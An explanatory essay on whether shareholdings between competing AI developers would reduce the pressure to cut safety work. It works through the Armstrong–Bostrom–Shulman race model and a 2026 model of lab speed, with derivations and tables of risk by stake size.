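# Shared stakes between competing AI developers as a way to protect safety in a race

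## Why would a stake in a rival make an AI developer more careful?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Making such a system safe takes time, and a company that takes the time may come second. One proposed remedy is a *shared stake*, which is any arrangement in which a developer or its owners gain financially when a rival succeeds, for example by owning part of the rival. If each company had such a stake in its competitors, it or its owners would lose less money by coming second, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety in order to come first.

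The question is relevant in late 2026 because AI developers and their staff now say publicly that rivalry makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing what standards other labs apply.

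### The race to the bottom on safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the trade-off between speed and safety. They use "responsible development" to include testing a system's safety and security during development, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay the release or drop the project if the results are bad. This takes money and staff that could have gone into building a less constrained system sooner. Responsible development can also reduce a product's performance or a company's revenue without causing a delay. For example, a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit is slower, and a company that declines to build a facial recognition system because of its likely misuse forgoes the revenue.

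How much the lost time matters depends on how valuable it is to be first. The first company to develop a technology may be able to keep its methods secret or patent them, and its customers may find it hard to switch later. It can also secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. If progress came in a sudden leap, the leader might be the equivalent of years ahead. But Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be weak or absent. A follower can use the leader's research without paying for it and enter the market knowing more about customers and the rules. According to some of the management literature they cite, latecomers often do better. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

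The case for shared stakes depends on first place paying much more than second, because a stake works by narrowing that gap. Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and none wins permanently.

Suppose leading brings much greater rewards than following, and one developer trims its testing to move faster. Its chance of leading rises and its rivals' chances fall, which gives each rival a reason to trim as well. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but every one of them is building a riskier system. They would all have preferred that nobody trimmed, but a developer that restores its testing alone falls behind. Economists call this a collective action problem, and in AI safety it is often called a "race to the bottom". Askell and colleagues think it could continue until winning is barely worthwhile,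 even for the winner.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for failures, which keeps their standards above a minimum. They expected that minimum to be lower for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any company or insurer could pay. They also noted that little regulation aimed at AI existed when they wrote in 2019. This point is the most likely to be out of date.

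Competition can also make developers more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because good recruits (and sometimes customers) favour them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided them, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some skepticism. He still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and his earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats common limits on the pace of progress as something companies have to coordinate, with help from governments.

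### What a stake in the rival changes

Safety work slows a developer down, and speed matters because winning the race is worth more than losing it. The argument for shared stakes is that a developer with a stake in its rival shares in the gains if the rival wins, which makes that difference smaller. It therefore has less to gain from cutting safety work, while a disaster would be just as bad.

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. The prize is the part of the gains from advanced AI that goes to whichever developer leads, excluding anything both would earn regardless. If neither company's owners hold shares in the other, A's owners receive 100 when A wins and nothing when B wins, so winning is worth 100 to them. If the two groups of owners trade shares until each holds three quarters of its own company and a quarter of the other, A's owners receive 75 when A wins and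 25 when B wins, so winning is worth the difference, 50.

So trading a quarter of the shares removes half of the reason to hurry. The trade takes 25 away from victory and adds 25 to defeat. If the developers are evenly matched, it also costs their owners nothing on average, since an even chance of 100 or 0 and an even chance of 75 or 25 both come to 50. (The owners of a developer that is well ahead would lose by an equal trade, and would presumably want something extra for it.)

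Suppose A cuts corners, wins, and causes a disaster that wipes out the prize. A's owners lose what a safe victory would have brought them, which is 100 without the trade and 75 with it. The trade therefore cuts the money they have at risk by a quarter, but it cuts their gain from winning by half, so the balance still shifts towards caution. They also stand to lose more than money, since a disaster that kills people, perhaps including the owners, is just as bad for someone with a diversified portfolio. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of such a race, in which the risk of disaster falls as each team minds its rivals' success less.

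Askell and colleagues do not propose shareholdings, but their account of cooperation helps to show which incentives a stake would change. They ask what a developer can expect if it is careful and its rival is not, or if it cuts corners while its rival is careful. A wide gap between winning and losing makes the first outcome worse and the second more tempting. Shared stakes reduce both effects. If A is careful and B overtakes it, A's owners still collect 25. If A cuts corners and overtakes a careful B, a quarter of the proceeds goes to B's owners.

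A stake may also increase trust indirectly. Askell and colleagues argue that a developer has more reason to be careful the more confident it is that its rival will be careful too. B can see from the share register that A has less to gain by cutting corners, so B has less reason to fear that A will do so, and less reason to cut corners first. This would work only if B believes that the people who run A respond to the financial incentive.

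Shared stakes can remove some of the pressure of the race, and so move two rivals towards the level of care that a company without rivals would choose. But Askell and colleagues observe that a company certain of coming first would still invest in safety only as far as the law and its customers give it reason to. (They treat companies as pure profit-seekers in order to study a bad case, and say that they don't find this a plausible picture of real ones.) Even a perfect arrangement would not give either company a new reason to protect people who own no shares in them. A share in a rival's profits also doesn't include any fame or influence the rival gains by winning.

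A stake also affects more than safety. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete as hard as ever in research. An agreement on testing standards might achieve that, but a share in a rival's profits reduces the gain from winning by any means, including by having better ideas.

### Kinds of stake

Some AI developers already own shares in others, and the forms that such links can take differ in ways that matter to the argument.

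A *cross-holding* is a block of shares that one competitor owns in another. If A buys a quarter of B, the cross-holding is one-way; if B also owns a quarter of A, it is mutual. A one-way holding already changes the sums on both sides. A's owners now receive 100 if A wins and 25 if B wins, while B's remaining owners receive 75 if B wins and nothing if A does. Winning is worth 75 to each group. (A has spent the purchase price whoever wins, so the price drops out of the comparison.)

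If each company holds a quarter of the other, the winner's outside shareholders end up with 80 and the loser's with 20, compared with 75 and 25 in the trade between owners. The winner's shareholders keep more because their company owns part of the loser, so some of the money that goes to the loser comes back.

In an *owner-level swap*, the shareholders of each developer trade some of their shares for shares in its rivals, as A's and B's owners did when each group gave the other a quarter of its company. The companies themselves own no stake in each other.

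*Common ownership* means that the same outside investors hold shares in several competitors. For example, a pension fund that owns 5 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B collects 5 per cent of the prize whichever of them wins. It therefore has a financial reason to want the prize to survive, but none to want either company to hurry.

A *passive stake* gives its holder a share of profit but no board seat, vote or other influence. If developer A owns a tenth of developer B in non-voting shares and has no other influence over B, its stake is passive. Whether a stake is passive depends on the rights that come with it, not on who holds it, so a cross-holding or a pension fund's shares may or may not be passive.

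### A claim on profit and a say in decisions

An ordinary share usually carries both a claim on the company's profit and a vote on how it is run. Lawyers can separate the two, and the argument depends heavily on which one a developer holds in its rival.

If A has a claim on B's profit, A loses less if B comes first, so it has less reason to rush its own work. This holds even if A has no vote at B and never learns anything about B's plans. With a vote, A could press B to test more thoroughly, but it could also press B to slow down for A's own commercial benefit. A seat on B's board might also let A see B's research. This kind of influence is a separate mechanism with its own dangers, and a passive stake doesn't include it.

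Control still matters inside each developer, because A's managers decide how much testing A does. If A itself owns a quarter of B, B's success shows up in A's accounts, so even a manager who cares only about A's financial results has a reason to consider it. An owner-level swap leaves A's accounts unchanged. A still wins 100 or nothing, and only its shareholders share in B's success. The swap slows A down only if A's managers look after their shareholders' wider interests, or if the shareholders have enough votes to insist. The pension fund is in an even weaker position, because 5 per cent of the votes is not enough to direct a company.

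A swap could transfer shares with or without votes. If the shares carry votes, each developer's original owners gain a quarter of the votes in the other. If they don't, A's original owners give up a quarter of A's profit but keep full control of A. They can then tell its managers to work at the pace that suits owners who will receive 75 if A wins and 25 if it loses.

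## What does the original race model say about the cost of coming second?

Armstrong and colleagues modelled how much safety a team will give up to avoid coming second. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, published the model as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The risk falls when teams mind a rival's success less, but how far it falls depends on what they know about each other. In one version of the model, most of the risk remains even when teams hardly mind losing.

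### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which everyone expects to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

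The value of µ determines how much capability matters compared with precautions. When µ is 0.5, the most capable team possible scores −0.5 with every precaution, and the least capable team scores 0 with none, so a team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes them all. When µ is 5, a strong team can often take every precaution and still win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a higher µ means a team gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety.

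Only the winner's safety affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

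Enmity (e) in this model is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, and it need not involve any dislike. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a team, a rival's victory is worth nothing, and a disaster is worth −900 because it would probably kill them. Compared with winning, the team loses 100 by coming second and 1,000 in a disaster, so e is 0.1. If the team counts only money and a disaster merely wipes out the prize, it loses 100 either way and e is 1. So e can be low because the loss from coming second is small or because the loss from a disaster is large. A stake in the rival would lower e by reducing the loss from coming second.

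Each team tries to maximize its expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

### If nobody knows anyone's capability

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the truth, because research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also counts luck as part of capability, according to *Superintelligence 28*, an online note on the book, and nobody knows their own luck in advance.

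Since every team has the same information, each chooses the same safety level, s, and wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, while the others stay at s.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, because the team's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width µ and the cut moves the whole range up by ε. The range loses a thin slice at the bottom, where the team would almost certainly have lost, and gains an equally thin slice at the top, where it is certain to win. The score has a probability of ε/µ of landing in each slice.

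If the team wins, its expected utility is s, because its AI works with probability s. If a rival wins, the team expects (1 − e)s. Winning is therefore worth se more than losing, and the gain from the cut is

εse/µ.

But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. A disaster costs it the whole utility of 1, so the cost of the cut is

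ε/n.

(Both expressions leave out terms in ε² and smaller, which hardly matter when ε is small.) At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so εse/µ = ε/n. Dividing by ε and rearranging gives

s = µ/(en).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose s = 1, the maximum safety level. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

In this version of the model, a partial reduction in enmity can therefore remove the whole risk. With two teams, enmity only has to fall to µ/2.

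### If each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability can use that knowledge to decide how safe to be. A strong team has a lot to lose from a disaster because it will probably win, even if it takes precautions. A weak team will probably lose unless it takes more risk by skipping them.

If two teams each take k units of safety for every unit of capability, so that s = kc, a team with one more unit of capability scores only 1 − k higher, because the other k goes to safety. Scores are therefore closer together than capabilities, and a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes a rival that is up to ε/(1 − k) more capable.

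The chance that the other team's capability falls in that band is ε/((1 − k)µ). Winning is worth se more than losing, which is now kce, so the expected gain from the cut is kceε/((1 − k)µ). The team would have won anyway if its rival was less capable, which has probability c/µ, so the expected loss from the cut is εc/µ. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling the common factor εc/µ gives ke/(1 − k) = 1, and so k = 1/(1 + e).

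Armstrong and colleagues derive the result for any number of teams:

s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

In equilibrium the most capable team wins. On average the highest of n capabilities is nµ/(n + 1), so if no team reaches the cap, the risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

This holds while µ is below en − e + 1. Above that, the strongest teams choose full safety, and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

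### If everyone knows everyone's capability

When all information is public, only the two most capable teams matter, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up will overtake it.

To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ ≥ e.

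If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions unless enmity is exactly zero. Lower enmity helps by reducing the lead a team needs before it can risk being careful.

The average gap is µ/(n + 1). If µ is less than e, no gap can be large enough for full safety, and the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is e or more, some leaders reach the cap, and the formula gains an extra term, + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

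### A worked example

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 0.5. The percentages are calculated from the formulas above and are not estimates of the risk from real AI.

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 67% | 0% |

At e = 0.5, for instance, teams with no information choose a safety level of 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. The risk is 78 per cent with private information (1 − 1/(3 × 1.5)) and 67 per cent with public information (1 − 0.5/1.5).

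Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. Cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 removes all the risk if no team knows any team's capability, ten percentage points if each team knows only its own, and about half the risk if every team knows every team's capability.

### Why low enmity may not be enough

The private-information column weakens the case for shared stakes. Even if a stake took both teams from full enmity to near indifference about who won, the risk in this example would fall only from 83 per cent to 67 per cent. Why would a team that hardly minds losing still build a dangerous AI?

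When e is close to 0, a team that takes more care can lose to a less capable, and therefore less safe, rival. In this case k is close to 1, so each team's safety nearly equals its capability and every score is close to zero. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.3, and therefore a safety of about 0.3, while its rival has a capability of 0.1. If the first team takes noticeably more care, it falls behind and the rival wins with a safety of about 0.1, which raises the risk from about 70 per cent to about 90 per cent.

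The derivation above doesn't show this directly because it uses a tiny change in safety. Such a change affects the result only against a rival of almost the same capability, who is almost equally safe, so the derivation includes only the loss from enmity. A larger change shows the other loss and confirms the explanation. Suppose a team adds enough safety to fall behind any rival whose capability is up to D below its own. With two teams, this requires only De/(1 + e) of extra safety, which is almost nothing when e is small. As e shrinks towards zero, so do the benefit of the extra safety and the loss from enmity. The remaining loss is that victory may go to a rival who is, on average, D/2 less capable and about that much less safe.

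The teams would all do better if they raised their safety together. At e = 0, full safety for everyone is also an equilibrium, since no team would gain by cutting its own. But with any enmity at all, the weakest teams would break it. In a two-team race where the other team took full precautions, a team with a capability below e would gain by cutting its safety. Slightly stronger teams would then have to cut theirs to stay ahead of it, and so on up the capability scale.

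The residual risk in the example is large because µ is only 0.5. With µ = 2, it would be about 8 per cent, because most winners would be capable enough to be fully safe.

The other feature is that the higher score always wins, so the least capable team has no chance and its own safety makes no difference to it. If luck gave every team some chance of winning, the least careful team would always have a reason to improve once it stopped minding who won, because it would either win more safely or lose to a more careful team. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and also lets the loser's safety affect the risk of disaster. It finds that, with private information, teams choose full safety as enmity approaches zero. The residual risk in the original model therefore looks sensitive to the model's assumptions,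 although with very little luck, enmity might have to be tiny before the risk disappeared.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest when teams have no information about where they stand. Without it, a team can't tell whether it is behind and needs to take risks or ahead with a rival close behind.

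Whether private or public information is worse depends on e and µ. Armstrong and colleagues say that private information is safer at e = 1, but their formulas give identical risks there as long as µ is below 1. In the example, public information is safer at every lower level of enmity. When µ is large, private information is safer, because a disaster then requires every team, including the winner, to be weak. This becomes very unlikely, whereas a disaster with public information only requires the top two teams to be close.

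With a passive stake, each developer knows no more about its rival's progress than before, but a seat on the rival's board might move the race from private towards public information. In the model, that could make the race safer or more dangerous.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent with no information, from 73 to 79 per cent with private information and from 42 to 67 per cent with public information. In the no-information case, each team is less likely to win, so a disaster caused by its own carelessness becomes less likely and weighs less in its decision, while the extra chance of winning it gets from cutting safety stays the same. With public information, the risk rises because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader in a larger field.

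Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when information is private and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

### What the authors recommend

Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about µ, because it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. They see more hope in lowering enmity, and suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. Closer relations might also let the teams agree on more safety than any would choose alone.

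*The IAEA Solution* later modeled the suggestion about sharing technology as a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse shareholdings or any other division of profits. Merger comes closest, and a second reason they recommend it is that it reduces the number of teams. If all the teams merged, the single remaining team would finish first whatever its score, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety and would choose s = 1.

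The case for smaller stakes extends their argument. It relies on e being a single number in the formulas, so that a given reduction has the same effect whether it comes from trust or from dividends. That seems right mathematically, but trust, joint projects and common aims would probably change much else about how two teams behave, while a shareholding might change only their financial incentives.

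### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple, and they add in the abstract of the 2016 version that the results would have to hold up in more realistic models. Some of the simplifications matter more than others for shared stakes.

In the original model, each team chooses its level of safety once and keeps to it until the race ends. A real developer can slow down if its systems start to behave alarmingly, or speed up when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at every date while safety research advances steadily. Under some conditions both race for ever. Restraint is easier to sustain if the firms care more about the future, the hazard is greater or safety research moves faster. Secrecy may also look worse in this kind of race than in the original model, where ignorance of capabilities favours safety.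 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose their pace, reports that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other. Real stakes would be uneven, since a company might own a tenth of one rival and nothing of another. The formulas don't cover that case, and averaging the enmities could mislead, because when information is public the outcome depends on whether one particular runner-up wants to overtake. Even teams with equal enmity can behave very differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause or race. Under some conditions the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking.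 This suggests that a stake may do the most good when the developer that is behind holds it.

The model also has a single winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice several companies release powerful systems, and any of these could cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous at high enmity. Each team's care then has less effect on the overall risk, so each has less reason to be careful.

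In the model, safety always slows a developer down. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and a developer would do that work even in a fierce race, so it makes sense to read s as covering only the precautions that slow a team down. A disaster in the model also affects everybody equally, although it need not be the end of the world. Bova and colleagues point out that a complete ban on the technology after a lesser disaster might fit the model just as well. If a disaster fell mainly on outsiders, it would harm the developers less, and their enmity as the model measures it would be higher.

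Finally, Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Such enmity is hard to imagine between two companies whose staff would suffer in the disaster, but easier to imagine between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Tolerating such a risk doesn't require enmity above 1, since teams with an enmity of 0.5 in the example above accept a risk of at least 50 per cent. But the model doesn't cover officials who fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, and a share of the rival's profits would probably do little to reassure them.

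## How large would the stakes have to be?

If two developers each owned a tenth of the other, the risk of disaster would barely change in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a newer model by the economist Li Gan implies that stakes of that size would remove a sizeable part of the risk. Neither model includes shareholdings, so the figures below for particular stakes are new calculations from the published formulas.

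### From shares to enmity

Enmity (e) is the loss from coming second as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. For owners who care only about money and have no stake in competing developers, e is 1.

Now suppose each company owns a fraction h of the other. A's value includes a fraction h of B's value, which itself includes a fraction h of A's, and so on. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, add up this chain for two companies and find that each is worth

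(own profit + h × rival's profit)/(1 − h²).

The divisor is the same whoever wins, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If A's victory is worth 1 to A, B's victory is worth h, and so

e = 1 − h.

In an owner-level swap, A's owners keep 1 − h of A and receive h of B. They get 1 − h of the prize if A wins and h if B wins, so B's victory is worth h/(1 − h) as much to them as A's. This gives

e = 1 − h/(1 − h).

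A swap lowers enmity more than a cross-holding of the same size because the owners also give up part of their own company. With stakes of a quarter, enmity is 0.67 for a swap and 0.75 for cross-holdings. In *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, Vives (2020) calculates the weight a manager in an ordinary product market puts on a rival's profit relative to the company's own, which economists call the coefficient of effective sympathy. With two companies and stakes of size h, the coefficient is h for cross-holdings and h/(1 − h) for swaps without votes. When only money counts, enmity is one minus this coefficient, which gives the same figures.

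### What the older model implies

When no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en). With two teams and µ = 0.5, as in the earlier example, that is 0.25/e. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Fraction held of the rival | Enmity with cross-holdings | Risk with cross-holdings | Enmity with a swap | Risk with a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
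| 10% | 0.90 | 72% | 0.89 | 72% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 67% | 0.67 | 63% |
| 33% | 0.67 | 63% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The risk reaches zero only when cross-holdings rise to 75 per cent, or when the owners swap 43 per cent.

Small stakes achieve little here because a stake multiplies the safety level the teams would have chosen without it. Cross-holdings of 10 per cent divide the starting safety level of 0.25 by 0.9, raising it only to 0.28. Larger stakes have a disproportionate effect. Swapping the first third of the shares removes 25 percentage points of risk, and swapping another tenth removes the remaining 50.

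These thresholds depend on how much capability matters. If µ is 1 instead of 0.5, the risk starts at 50 per cent and disappears with cross-holdings of 50 per cent or a swap of 33 per cent. The thresholds also depend on what the teams know. At µ = 0.5, a 25 per cent swap lowers the risk only from 83 to 80 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 75 per cent if all teams know each other's.

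Assuming that owners care only about money may understate the effect of stakes. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the owners also fear the disaster itself, valuing it at −100 rather than 0. Even without a stake, enmity (e) is then 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. After a 10 per cent swap, victory is worth 80 more than defeat and 190 more than a disaster, so enmity falls to 0.42 and the risk to 41 per cent. A 25 per cent swap reduces the risk to 13 per cent, and a 29 per cent swap removes it.

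The swap lowers enmity more when the owners mainly fear for their lives, because it doesn't change their fear of the disaster. A 10 per cent swap then lowers enmity by nearly 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for owners who think only of money.

### Stakes on one side

Two companies need not hold equal stakes in each other. Under the formula for a company's value, its enmity depends on how much of its rival it owns, not on how much the rival owns of it. López and Vives mention the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan. At the time, Renault owned 44.3 per cent of Nissan, and Nissan owned 15 per cent of Renault. In a race of this kind, Renault's enmity would have been 0.56 and Nissan's 0.85.

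A one-way stake therefore softens only the holder. If A buys a quarter of B, A's enmity falls to 0.75 and B's stays at 1. Winning is worth only 75 to B's remaining owners, but they would also lose only 75 if B won and caused a disaster, so the ratio is unchanged. (It would fall somewhat if they feared the disaster itself.)

The formula for the safety level assumes equal enmities, but each team's level can be found separately by the same balancing of gains and losses. If A holds a quarter of B, A chooses a safety level of about 0.31 and B about 0.29, and the risk is about 70 per cent. This one-sided holding achieves more than half of the improvement from a mutual cross-holding, which lowers the risk to 67 per cent. B becomes more careful even though its enmity hasn't changed, because A's caution makes B more likely to win and therefore to be the team whose mistakes cause the disaster.

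### When a stake becomes control

Cross-holdings of 75 per cent would leave outsiders with only a quarter of each company. If the shares carried votes, each company would control the other, and it would be odd to call them rivals. López and Vives avoid this by assuming that cross-holdings carry no votes and that a controlling shareholder still makes each company's decisions. At 75 per cent, that shareholder would be running a company in which others held most of the financial interest. Even Renault's 44.3 per cent is well below that, and competition law might block much smaller holdings. Companies therefore couldn't get the older model's full benefit from anything like an ordinary minority investment.

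A smaller stake can also be more effective if it carries votes. Vives considers managers who weigh each shareholder's interests by their votes. Suppose A's and B's owners swap a quarter of their shares with the votes attached. A's managers then give three quarters of the weight to A's original owners, who hold three quarters of A and a quarter of B. They give the remaining quarter to B's original owners, who hold a quarter of A and three quarters of B. Overall, A's managers put a weight of 0.625 on A's profit and 0.375 on B's, so they count B's profit 0.6 times as much as A's.

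If the swapped shares carry votes, enmity falls to 0.4 and the risk to 38 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the same swap without votes. A voting swap of about 31 per cent would remove the risk. These figures are probably optimistic, because an owner with three quarters of the votes can ignore the other shareholders, and managers may not follow their shareholders' wider interests.

### A race in which every lab's speed is dangerous

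*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three labs choose how fast to advance during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

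A lab that goes faster arrives sooner, but knows less about safety at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize. Arriving first makes a lab more likely to win. In the main version, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

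Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe at each moment of the takeoff period. V, the "value of a month", is how much this total falls if the labs take one more month. A value of 1 per cent means that a month of delay lowers the total by 0.01. In the main version V falls as the labs slow down, so they keep slowing until it no longer justifies the cost of waiting. When the labs race, they stop where

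V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later. π is the prize's share of the labs' total value, and κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early.

To see where this comes from, consider a lab that delays by a month while the others don't:

- It lowers the total hazard by only V/N, because each lab causes one Nth of the danger.
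- It gets its money a month later, which costs a fraction r of its value.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N. Only the part π of its value depends on the prize, so this costs κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab stops slowing down when the benefit, V/N, equals the sum of the two costs, r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition V = rN + κ(N − 1)π. Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle because a lab accepts another month of delay only if V exceeds it.

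With three labs, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, the hurdle would be r, only 0.25 per cent. This is because someone wins the prize at any pace, so the contest no longer affects the hurdle, and because the combined payoff includes the danger to all the labs.

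Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the prize doesn't depend on speed, they take 55 months and the risk is 12 per cent. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. Because this rule is the joint-profit benchmark, the remaining 6 per cent reflects only the labs' interests.

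### How much the contest explains

The gap between racing and the common rule has two causes. The labs are competing for a prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes about 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all of its own hazard, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every reason for speed. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

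The contest also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. Gan refits the model so that full speed carries a 25 per cent risk. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 per cent a month, and the common rule brings the risk to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if this change is made first and 20 per cent if it is made second, with an average of 44 per cent.

None of these numbers is an estimate of real risk. The takeoff time, the 75 per cent risk and the number of companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offers the figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan assumes that the labs spend exactly half their computing power on capability research, then sets κ, the strength of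 the contest between them, to produce that pace. If full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ can produce it.

### Adding shareholdings

Suppose the owners of the N labs swap shares so that each lab's owners hold a fraction h of every rival and 1 − (N − 1)h of their own lab. With three labs and h = 10 per cent, each lab's owners would have 80 per cent of their own lab and 10 per cent of each of the other two.

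The benefit is the same as before. A catastrophe would destroy every lab, so the owners' whole portfolio is at risk however they have divided it. The cost of waiting for the money shrinks, because the delay affects only their own lab, of which they now hold 1 − (N − 1)h. The cost of falling behind in the contest shrinks more. Whatever chance their lab loses goes to its rivals, and the owners hold h of those. They lose only the difference between the two holdings, which is 1 − (N − 1)h − h, or 1 − Nh. The condition becomes

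V = Nr(1 − (N − 1)h) + κ(N − 1)π(1 − Nh).

This matches Gan's results in two cases. Without stakes, h is 0 and this reduces to the original condition. When h is 1/N, every group owns an equal part of every lab. The second term then disappears and the first becomes r, the hurdle under the common rule.

For three labs, each percentage point of h lowers the hurdle by 0.24 percentage points. The next table gives the hurdle from the formula and a rough estimate of the risk, interpolated between pairs of hurdles and risks in the paper.

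| Owners' stake in each rival | Stake in own lab | Hurdle (% a month) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.3 | 75% |
| 5% | 90% | 7.1 | about 67% |
| 10% | 80% | 5.9 | about 59% |
| 20% | 60% | 3.5 | about 40% |
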